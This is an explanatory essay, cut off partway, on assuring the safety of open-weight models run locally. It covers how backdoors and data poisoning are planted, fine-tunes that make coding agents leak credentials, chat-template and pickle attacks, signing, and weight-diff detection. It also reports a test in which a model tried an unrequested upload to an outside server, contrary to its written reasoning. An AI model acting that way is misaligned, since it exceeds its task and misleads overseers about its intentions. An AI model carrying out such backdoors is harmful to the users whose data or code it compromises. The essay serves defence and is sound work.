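# Assuring the safety of open-weight AI models run on one's own hardware

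## What a downloaded model contains and how hidden behaviour gets in

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone may download the weights, but the developer usually doesn't release the training data. Local deployment means running such a model on hardware the user controls, so prompts and documents need not be sent to an outside provider. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet.

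Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that organisations running open weights may have to supply the safety controls that a provider would otherwise handle, as Help Net Security reported in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Before adding those controls, an organisation also has to establish whether the particular model is safe to run at all. A model might work well for months and then behave differently under a condition that nobody tested. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated safety claim, for a stated use and a stated threat. It is hard to achieve for a downloaded model because hidden behaviour is easy to introduce and leaves little that an inspector can recognise.

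### The files, and the program that runs them

Many people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can publish model files in folders called repositories. A typical download holds:

- the weight tensors, which are large tables of numbers and make up nearly all of the download by size
- a configuration file with the model's dimensions (how many layers, how wide), so that other software knows how to arrange the tables
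- a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model takes in
- a chat template, a small formatting program that turns a conversation into the single run of text the model expects
- sometimes code as well, for instance a script that loads the model.

The downloaded files do nothing until a separate program, called an inference engine, loads the tensors into memory and does the arithmetic. The Hugging Face repository *Lexia.V0.05* lists Transformers, vLLM and SGLang among the software that can use its files. The repository is in a third party's name but carries the description of Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

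The weights are a table of numbers, so they cannot open a network connection or delete a file themselves. Hidden behaviour in them can cause harm only through the model's output: text that a person believes, code that a person runs, or commands that an agent program (software that lets a model operate a computer) executes. Code in the download is a more familiar danger. The Hacker News reported in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) that a fake copy of an OpenAI repository carried a script that installed data-stealing malware.

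The model files on a user's disk have often been repackaged by someone other than the developer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, tried Alibaba's model on a small desktop machine. The model has 125 billion parameters, or weights, which would take up 250 GB at two bytes each. He ran copies of 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB that a different group, Unsloth, had made by quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision. A local user may therefore be relying on a repackager as well as on the developer.

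### Weights that anyone can read and nobody can interpret

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 16 GB. A few lines of code can print every weight, but a single weight has no meaning on its own.

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. The basic step inside a layer multiplies a list x by a table of weights W, so that each output is a weighted sum:

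y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + W₁₃x₃ + …

Each layer computes weighted sums that often have thousands of terms. After dozens of layers, with simple non-linear steps between them, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. A behaviour can depend on many weights, each of which can also affect many other behaviours. An inspector who suspects a rule such as "if the year is 2027, do this" therefore can't find it by looking up a single entry.

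Like a model file, a compiled program looks like a mass of numbers when opened raw. But the processor's manual defines what each instruction means, and reverse-engineering tools can translate the numbers back into steps a specialist can follow. The code-security company Semgrep bases its argument in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) on this difference between programs and models. Someone who receives a program of doubtful origin can always reverse engineer it, but they can't do the same with a model, because mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, is still a research problem. Semgrep even claims that reverse engineering gives a total description of what a program does.

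That comparison overstates how easy software is to inspect, since large or deliberately scrambled programs also defeat analysts. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Chaos Labs makes a version of it that still holds. With code, an investigator could at least point to a suspicious passage and reason about its privileges and the damage it might do, whereas a weight file has no such passage.

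More than 70 firms, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, describe open weights in almost the opposite terms. In a July 2026 letter that CBS News quoted in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they wrote that open models "increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Both claims can be true. An outsider who has the weights can run the model as often as they like, record its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and compare one copy with another. Users of a hosted model can do little of this. Open weights therefore make it possible to search for faults, but they can't be read in a way that would show when all the faults have been found.

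Semgrep's other comparison is with Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson described a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, that someone had altered to insert a backdoor into whatever it compiled, including new versions of itself. A user could read the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong, rebuild the compiler from it and still end up with the backdoor, because the old compiler did the rebuilding. Thompson concluded that inspecting a program is not enough, since you are also trusting everything used to build it.

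Models have ancestors in much the same way. Someone makes a fine-tune by training an existing base model further, starting from all of its weights. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper on Cisco's website, notes that public documentation traces some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to Alibaba's Qwen base weights, and others to Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own base. The release name does not show which base a model started from, so a buyer who picks Nemotron to avoid a Chinese base model may get one anyway unless they read the documentation.

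If anything, the analogy understates how hard it is to find hidden behaviour in a model. Thompson's backdoor was missing from the compiler's source code, but a patient analyst could have found it by reverse engineering the compiled program. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training procedure, and outsiders seldom have either. F5 Labs researchers, quoted by Help Net Security on Chinese open-weight models, note that in most cases the developer does not disclose the data at all.

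### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example. A model was trained to write English as usual until a particular string of characters appeared in the text, then switch to German. The string is the trigger and the switch to German is the payload.

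They judged the result by three rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model switched language. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it stayed in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing a similar but wrong string on which it stayed in English. An attacker wants all three close to 1. High near-trigger accuracy is especially bad for a tester, who may guess almost the right string and still see normal behaviour.

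Chaos Labs describes backdoors triggered by a situation rather than a particular string, such as a session that already looks like the work of a system administrator. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a July 2026 experiment with such a backdoor, whose payload only printed one line. The experimenter put the same backdoor into five well-known open models, using one small fine-tune for each, and got the same outcome in every model he validated. AISLE says these triggers are harder to train because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn to respond to the wrong one. But when the training works, a search for suspicious text won't find the trigger.

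### Where hidden behaviour comes from

Hidden behaviour can come from the original developer, from someone who alters or repackages the model afterwards, or from accidental faults in training. Each source needs separate treatment, because a check that deals with one may be useless against another.

The developer has the most power to introduce hidden behaviour. It chooses the data, runs every stage of training and publishes the official files, so those files would contain any backdoor it built. Outsiders could also plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. Much training text comes from the public web, where strangers can write, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. They also mention outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data as a possible but less studied source of backdoors.

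People without any access to the developer can also add hidden behaviour by downloading the weights, changing them and uploading the result, perhaps under a similar name. Some newer models have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by editing this memory, changing about 0.02% of the model's parameters, in an attack they named BadEngram. People can also make a model less safe by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks.

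According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), both malicious activity and benign failures can produce behaviour that appears normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions.

A case from October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete with Alibaba's, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead surveyed the computer around it and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, as CNA reported in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Its written reasoning had indicated that it would not do this. The request failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but at that rate a service handling 10 million agent actions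 a week could see up to 100 attempts weekly.

Outside researchers mostly thought this was a by-product of training. According to The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, they reasoned that Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice set-ups, and if these routinely stored files on the company's own servers, the model would have learned to save files there. Critics added that Cohere had steered the model in its follow-up tests by giving it the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help, and it released the raw records. It offered two explanations, leftovers from training or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and conceded that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which is right, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba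 Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). A by-product of training seems more likely, but a user whose files went to the wrong server would have the same problem either way.

### How little poisoned data it takes

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data. In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

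Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters), mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text and used three random starts for each setting, for a total of 72 models. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure because it sharply raises perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing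 Institute, reports that with 500 documents most of the curves for the different sizes fell within one another's error bars.

There are two possible reasons why the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the training data hardly does. Training adjusts the weights, one batch of text at a time, to make that batch easier to predict. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so perhaps little in it weakens the planted association. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

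The pattern held when they poisoned a fine-tune. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger accompanied them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well the attack worked. The poisoned model behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well as an unpoisoned fine-tune on standard benchmarks.

Souly and colleagues did not show that poisoning during pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) can produce persistent behaviour, although Semgrep, for one, cites their work as evidence that it can. Developers train a pretrained model further to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and the study did not test whether a backdoor survives a realistic version of that stage. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The pretraining payloads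 were also simple. It is still unknown whether making an agent steal files on cue would take 250 documents or many more, and what happens in models far above 13 billion parameters.

An attacker who alters a finished model avoids most of this uncertainty, because nobody retrains the model between the alteration and the download. Two demonstrations from 2026 did this. Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to alter a model. Afterwards the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

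ProjectDiscovery, another security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, it leaked the project's credentials when its trigger appeared. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that "almost nothing you run today would notice".

Security companies gain from alarming results, and each of these is a single demonstration. But the low numbers are consistent with the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, who don't sell a defence against backdoors. Cost evidently doesn't protect users, but this kind of attacker still has to get people to download the altered copy instead of the original.

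### Whether anyone has done it

Semgrep stated on 10 July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The closest cases do not contradict this. AISLE cites a model called PoisonGPT as a case from the wild, but it was a demonstration. Cohere's finding about Qwen concerns a widely used family of models, but there is no evidence of intent, and most outside readers doubt it. In November 2026 a researcher who had scanned more than 3 million repositories found malware in five "uncensored" models (copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests). According to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the malware was in the files and chat templates, not in the learned weights.

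The lack of reported backdoors is more reassuring if a real one would probably have been discovered. If the chance of discovery was one in ten, the lack of reports has a probability of 0.9 if a backdoor exists and 1 if none does, so by Bayes' rule it lowers the odds of a backdoor by only 10%. If the chance was nine in ten, it lowers the odds by 90%. Nobody knows the true chance, but it is presumably higher for a crude payload in a model with millions of users than for a backdoor triggered by one company's name. Semgrep singles out backdoors aimed at a specific end user as the hardest to assess.

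### What an assurance claim has to name

Evidence can support a safety claim about a model only if the claim specifies a behaviour, a use and an adversary. "This model is safe" specifies none of these, so no one can check it.

The behaviour comes first because people disagree about what counts as a fault. For example, developers train models to refuse requests about offensive hacking, and Semgrep remarks that what one user calls poisoning, another calls an alignment problem. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance sorts possible harms into five categories and 30 specific types. A user can infer very little about one type, such as leaked passwords, from evidence about another, such as biased answers.

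What a payload can reach depends on how the model is used. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor leaked credentials because the model was working inside an agent that had access to them. In a chat window with no access to files or a network, the same model would have had no credentials to leak.

The claim's description of the adversary has to include what the defender knows. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets a good example by stating that it assumes the defender has the weights, lacks the training data, and knows what the attacker is trying to achieve. A local user normally meets the first two conditions. The third is a strong assumption, and a detection method that depends on it may not help someone who has no particular attack in mind.

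A checkable claim might be that no change made after the developer released the model causes this copy to insert false figures when an office uses it to summarise documents without tools or network access. A user could support much of that claim by showing that the copy is identical to the developer's release, but this would provide almost no assurance if the developer is the suspected party.

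## Checking the files, the configuration and the source

Before running a downloaded model, a user can check whether loading it could execute code, read the settings that came with it, and compare its files with the developer's release. Most of this is ordinary software security applied to model files. These checks take little effort or AI expertise and work well against malware and tampering, but they reveal almost nothing about what the model learned in training.

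### Pickle and safetensors

To share a model, a developer writes its tables of weights to a file, and the user's software rebuilds the tables from that file. For years the usual format was pickle, which comes with the programming language Python and can save almost any Python object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why that flexibility is dangerous. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, and loading the file runs them. Many of the instructions just create numbers and lists, but some import a Python function by name, and others call that function with values from the file.

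Ordinary models need to call functions during loading to rebuild their own objects. The file's maker chooses the function and can pick one that runs operating-system commands. The command then runs as the model loads, before anyone has typed a prompt.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to avoid the problem. A safetensors file holds only the weight values, so loading it involves very few kinds of operation and never calls a function named in the file. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues regard it as secure. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX and HDF5, two older model formats, among those in which an attacker can hide code that runs on loading. Kellas and colleagues agree that someone could abuse ONNX in certain settings but know of no real attack that has done so.

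Pickle files are still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Many other repositories offered both formats, because people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old file in place for older software. So even when a repository has a safetensors file, the user has to make sure their software loads that file, and the simplest way is not to download the pickle at all.

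PyTorch, the most common library for building and running models, offers a partial remedy with its "weights-only" loader, which lets a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. This loader became the default in November 2024. Kellas and colleagues tested the approved list against 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one model that needed a function not on the list. Some libraries therefore switch the protection off. The language-processing library flair does so to load its own models, one of which had over a million downloads, and a user who relies on PyTorch's default would have no particular reason to notice.

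### What malware scanners catch

Model scanners read a file without running it and look for functions that malware tends to use. *Models Are Codes* (2024), which describes a scanner built for Hugging Face, gives a typical list: functions that execute text as code, run system commands, open network connections, delete or move files, read details of the machine, or encrypt data. The list also includes everyday functions for opening a file or joining parts of a file path. Flagging every use of these would flag a lot of harmless code, so the scanner also traces how data flows through a loading script.

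Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials, collected details of the user's system, or opened a connection that let an attacker control the machine. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel cite a count by another security company, JFrog, of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or about 0.04% of uploads. The risk is probably lower than that for someone who picks a well-known model, and it is higher for someone who downloads an obscure copy, but the count doesn't show by how much.

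An attacker can get around a list of forbidden functions by using a function that isn't on it or by reaching a forbidden one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built a model for each method, and both models got past two leading scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reported new attacks of this general kind that evaded ten scanners and four model-hosting sites, with one variant evading detection 63% of the time across the scanners. Scanners also flag harmless models. Hugging Face's tool warned of suspicious imports in the flair model, and Kellas and colleagues cleared it only after reading both its operations and the library's source code, which few users would do for every warning.

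Kellas and colleagues propose working out in advance what a harmless model from a given library needs to do, and refusing everything else. Their loader, PickleBall, blocked all 84 malicious models in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, so about 50 harmless models failed to load. Even with no misses in 84 attempts, the true miss rate could be around 3.5% (the usual 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). That estimate covers only attacks resembling those in the test set, some of which were synthetic. The researchers say that attackers could still misuse code that the loader permits.

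A clean scan of a pickle file is weak evidence that the file is safe. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warns against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety. Loading only safetensors files removes the risk that these scans are meant to detect.

A safetensors file can still carry malware. Verma and Patel describe EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid a malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights with little effect on performance. Loading and running the model does not start the hidden program. Other software would have to extract and start it, so the danger again lies in the code that accompanies the weights.

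### The configuration and remote code

A safe weight format doesn't help if the user's software runs a script from the model's repository. Models sometimes need to ship with code, because the standard libraries can run common designs but a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the code for it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user sets an option named trust_remote_code.

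*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library then downloads Python files from the repository, recognises some by name and executes them with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. The code could therefore read whatever the user can read. The paper's example of a model that people load this way is DeepSeek-R1. It is well known and respectable, which is part of the problem, because users get used to switching the option on.

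Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hosting sites. They also read more than 600 online discussions among developers, many of whom were confused about what running remote code implies. Unsafe defaults were widespread, and the sites differed considerably in how strictly they enforced protections.

They consider an attacker who copies a good model, adds malicious code and publishes it as an improved version, and one who takes over a trusted developer's account. They also warn that an attacker could tamper with the cached copy on a user's own machine without changing the original repository. Reading the repository's code therefore protects a user only if the software later runs that same version. Fixing the download to one exact version guards against changes to the repository, but not against tampering with the cached copy.

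Reading the code is practical because there usually isn't much of it. Automatic tools help too, although Siddiq and colleagues caution that the "security smells" these tools report are often just poor practice that can't be exploited. It is best if the model loads with the option switched off, because then no one needs to read the repository's code.

Configuration files can cause harm even when they contain no code. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes settings that make software fetch files from a website or another repository. One setting, _name_or_path, identifies a model's source, and an attacker could change it to point to a malicious repository. The paper's detection tool, ConfigScan, checks whether the value matches the name of the repository the file came from. A mismatch is worth investigating but is weak evidence of an attack by itself, because a fine-tuned model's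 configuration may legitimately name its base model.

### The tokenizer and the chat template

The tokenizer is normally a table that links pieces of text to numbers. Someone who edited an entry could make the software display a different piece of text from the one the model chose, with the weights untouched. No malware scanner would object, because the table contains no code. Comparing the file with the developer's copy would reveal the change at once. (Some models need a tokenizer with its own Python code, and that falls under remote code.)

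The chat template deserves closer attention because it is a program. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows how exposed it is in GGUF, a format popular for local deployment. A GGUF file consists of a header, then a block of settings, then the weights, which are usually quantised. The template is text in the settings block. The inference engine applies it automatically, and anyone with ordinary file-editing tools can change it.

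Because a template can contain conditions, an altered one could add a hidden instruction to the model's input only when a certain word appears in the conversation. This would be a backdoor, with the word as its trigger and the instruction as its payload, but creating it requires no poisoned data or training. The user probably wouldn't see the instruction, since chat programs generally show the conversation and not the formatted text sent to the model. Testing the weights alone wouldn't reveal it either.

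It is also the easiest backdoor to find, because a person can read the template and a text-comparison tool can quickly show any differences from the developer's version. Repackagers sometimes correct honest mistakes in templates, so a difference needs to be read and doesn't by itself prove tampering. A cautious user can instead give the inference engine the developer's own template, which programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM allow. Real attacks have already used chat templates, as the infected "uncensored" models carried malware in theirs too.

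### Flaws in the loading software

A file that contains only data can still do damage if the program that opens it has a bug. The header of a GGUF file gives the number of tensors, and further entries give each tensor's shape and position in the file. A loader that uses these figures unchecked might read or write outside the memory set aside for the model, which is a well-known way for an attacker to take control of a program with a malformed file. Examining the model won't protect against this, but updating the inference engine promptly and running it from an account with few privileges will help.

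The engine also depends on other people's code. Verma and Patel describe a 2022 incident in which an attacker published a malicious package under the name torchtriton, a component that PyTorch used. The package collected data from the machines that installed it. Even a careful check of every model file would not have prevented this.

### Hashes and signatures, step by step

Hashes and signatures show only whether a file is the one the developer released, whereas the earlier checks look for problems in the file itself. This is useful because models are, as Google (2025) puts it, an "uninspectable collection of weights", and a user who can't read the weights can at least establish where they came from.

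A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. If one bit of one weight changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two files with the same hash can therefore be treated as identical.

That is useful only if the user has the right hash to compare with. If the hash stands on the same web page as the download, someone who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out how this works for a model, which normally consists of many files:

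1. The developer's signing tool computes a hash for each file in the release, including the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest, in a fixed layout.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The user's tool checks the signature with the public key. If this succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest.
5. The user's tool computes fresh hashes from the files on disk and compares each with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to reject the model.

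A single signature over the whole manifest is safer than a separate one for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine authentic weights with an authentic but outdated configuration, and every file would pass. The manifest also exposes files added after signing, such as a new script, because they won't be on the list. CoSAI suggests that hosting sites could reject uploads containing such files. It also recommends that users verify the files right after downloading and again just before loading, since the copy on disk might have changed in between.

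Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a criminal can produce a valid signature in his own name. The user therefore has to decide beforehand whose signature to accept. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for signing models, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. The standard supports ordinary keys, company certificates and Sigstore, a free signing service that ties a signature to an online login so that developers needn't guard a key for years. The command that verifies a Sigstore signature requires the user to name both the expected identity and the service that vouches for it.

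A successful check shows that nobody has altered the files since the holder of that identity signed them. CoSAI concludes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor changing the model. This seems right if users verify the signature, and the benefit is substantial because distributors have weaknesses. Verma and Patel mention that the security company Wiz found exposed access tokens and poor isolation on Hugging Face's platform in 2023. Signing also protects against someone who hijacks a developer's upload account, unless the same stolen login lets them sign.

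A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the model between the two. It also wants developers to sign other claims, for example that they trained the model on certain data or that it reached a certain test score. Signing a claim doesn't make it true, but if it turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and users can stop trusting that developer. Cryptographic proof of how the training was done would be much stronger evidence, and is part of the question of certifying a model.

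### Bills of materials, and how many publishers sign

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For software, it names the components and their versions. The SPDX 3.0 standard includes a version for AI that adds the model's authors, datasets, origin and software environment. Verma and Patel consider these lists poorly suited to finding backdoors. A list can correctly name a large web dataset even if 250 of its documents are poisoned. The lists are more useful once someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, because a company with proper records can work out within the hour which of its models used it. Verma and Patel propose an extended standard that would also record weight hashes, each round of fine-tuning and the results of tests for triggers. They work for a company that sells AI security products, but the proposal doesn't depend on those products.

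tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a blog post, dates version 1.0 of the OpenSSF project's signing software to April 2025 and remarks that the software industry already had the tools for signing but had never applied them to models. Adoption is harder to measure, and the clearest examples are a few large companies. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the standard, NVIDIA signs all the models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and Google has been prototyping signatures for its Kaggle site. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) describes the same scheme from the publisher's side. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal earlier changes made inside the company.

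Verma and Patel, writing about models in general, say that developers rarely sign them and that sites rarely enforce even simple checksums. A local user in 2026 should therefore expect many models to be unsigned. The user can instead compare the files' hashes with ones the developer has published somewhere else, such as its own website. An attacker would then have to control both places to pass off an altered file.

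### Quantised copies break the chain

Many local users run quantised copies of a model rather than the developer's files. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart, weights of 0.137 and 0.142 both become 0.14. The smaller of the two Qwen copies that Willison tried works out at about 4.6 bits per weight instead of 16.

Rounding changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Nor can anyone undo the rounding to recover the original and check that, because the difference between 0.137 and 0.142 has been lost. A mismatch therefore can't distinguish an honest quantised copy from a tampered one. CoSAI says that whoever alters a model, whether by quantising or fine-tuning it, should sign the result. The user can then confirm that the copy comes from the repackager, but still has to trust that the repackager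 did nothing besides rounding.

A user with enough disk space can avoid this by downloading the signed original, verifying it and quantising it themselves, which takes far less computing power than training. Alternatively, if the repackager has published the exact tool, version and settings, and the process gives the same output every time, one other person can repeat it and compare hashes on everyone's behalf.

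When neither is possible, less exact methods are available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions techniques for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and others for marking weights so that copies remain recognisable after modification. These can show that a file descends from a certain model, but not that rounding is the only change made to it.

Quantisation can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. Besides the weakened protections that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn about, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports a similar effect on watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns that identify a text as a particular model's output. According to work it cites by Gloaguen and colleagues, quantisation and other common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. In both cases, a property that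 the developer deliberately gave the model weakened without an obvious loss of quality. Quantisation could also introduce a behaviour that the original model doesn't show. Safety tests of the original therefore don't establish that the quantised copy is safe, so a careful user tests the exact file they intend to run.

### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA put these checks first in their joint white paper of October 2026, listed on Microsoft's security blog as *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. They advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which in practice means using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file received is the file originally published. They give this advice because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, an organisation should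 record the model's integrity as an open risk.

This order also makes practical sense because a test result applies only to the files that were tested. If a company tests a model and later downloads it again for its production machines, the repository may by then hold a newer version. Without hashes, the company may never realise that its results are for a different model. The same problem affects tests run by others. In December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools that it developed with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public safety leaderboard now uses the two companies' list of risks. A good score on that leaderboard is evidence about a local user's copy only if that copy is the version that was scored or a faithful derivative of it.

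NVIDIA has an interest in this advice, because it helped write the signing standard and signs its own models. The advice is still sound, though a strict reading would mean recording an open risk for many of the models that people run at home. The slogan is also true in reverse, since even complete provenance doesn't establish how a model behaves.

### A backdoored model that passes every check

Suppose an accounting office wants a model to summarise clients' files. A contractor who supplied fine-tuning examples has planted a backdoor that makes the model misstate one figure whenever a certain company's name appears. The developer, unaware of this, publishes the weights as safetensors and signs the release.

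The office's checks all give correct results but miss the backdoor, because it consists entirely of weight values that the developer signed in good faith. The files contain only tensors, so a malware scan finds no malicious code. The model loads without remote code. The configuration points to the right repository, and the tokenizer and chat template are the developer's own. The signature belongs to the developer, and every hash matches the manifest. The bill of materials accurately lists the contractor's dataset.

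Suppose that, before checking the signature, the office saw a 2% chance that someone had tampered with the files after release, a 1% chance that the developer's own weights contained a backdoor, and a 97% chance that neither was true. A tampered copy would almost certainly have failed the check, so the files' passing it reduces the 2% to almost nothing. A model with a backdoor already in the signed weights would pass as surely as a clean one, so the ratio between those two probabilities stays at 1 to 97. The chance of a backdoor in the developer's weights is now about 1 in 98, or 1.02%, slightly higher than before the check.

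## Comparing the weights with those of a trusted model

A signature can confirm that a file is the developer's own, but many users want a version that someone has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tune's hash never matches the base model's. If the user has a trusted copy of the base model, they can subtract its weights from the fine-tune's and look for signs of a backdoor in the difference. This doesn't require running the suspect model, so it can't set off a backdoor, and the user doesn't need to guess the trigger.

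### Why a difference alone means little

The comparison takes one table of weights from the suspect model and the same table from the trusted model, called the reference. The weight difference is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

The subtraction goes entry by entry. If an entry is 0.1372 in the suspect model and 0.1370 in the reference, the difference is 0.0002. If every difference in every table is zero, the models are identical, which comparing hashes would have shown with less work.

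All fine-tuning changes weights, so a non-zero ΔW is not evidence of a backdoor. The size of ΔW is also weak evidence, because it depends on ordinary choices such as how long the training ran and how far each step moved the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared harmless fine-tunes of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-0.5B model and found that the change to a given part of the model ranged from about 0.6 to 1.3 times the typical amount. An inspector therefore has to find a pattern in ΔW that harmless training would be unlikely to produce.

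### Finding "ledger" in the weights

Khilar's paper, from November 2026, describes such a pattern for triggers made of particular words. The test models answered questions about capital cities, which often included an answer suggested by the user. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Peru and say they think it is Quito. A clean model still answers Lima. To plant a backdoor, Khilar put a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" in front of an eighth of the training prompts and trained the model to agree with the user on those prompts.

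Other training prompts began with decoys such as "Quartz tally:" or "Basalt ledger:" and kept their honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase mattered. The finished models agreed with the user's wrong suggestion on almost every triggered prompt. They still answered about 88% of the other prompts correctly, about the same as clean models.

The tokenizer cuts the trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. If training taught the model to react to "ledger", the tables that first take in that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar's method looks for this as follows:

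1. Run the trusted base model on each of the 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the list of numbers, x, that reaches each early layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU, and the user can reuse the results for every fine-tune of that base.
2. Multiply ΔW by x for each token. The product is the change that fine-tuning made to the table's output for that token, and its length, ‖ΔW x‖, is the token's raw score. Where several tables read the token at the same point, average their scores.
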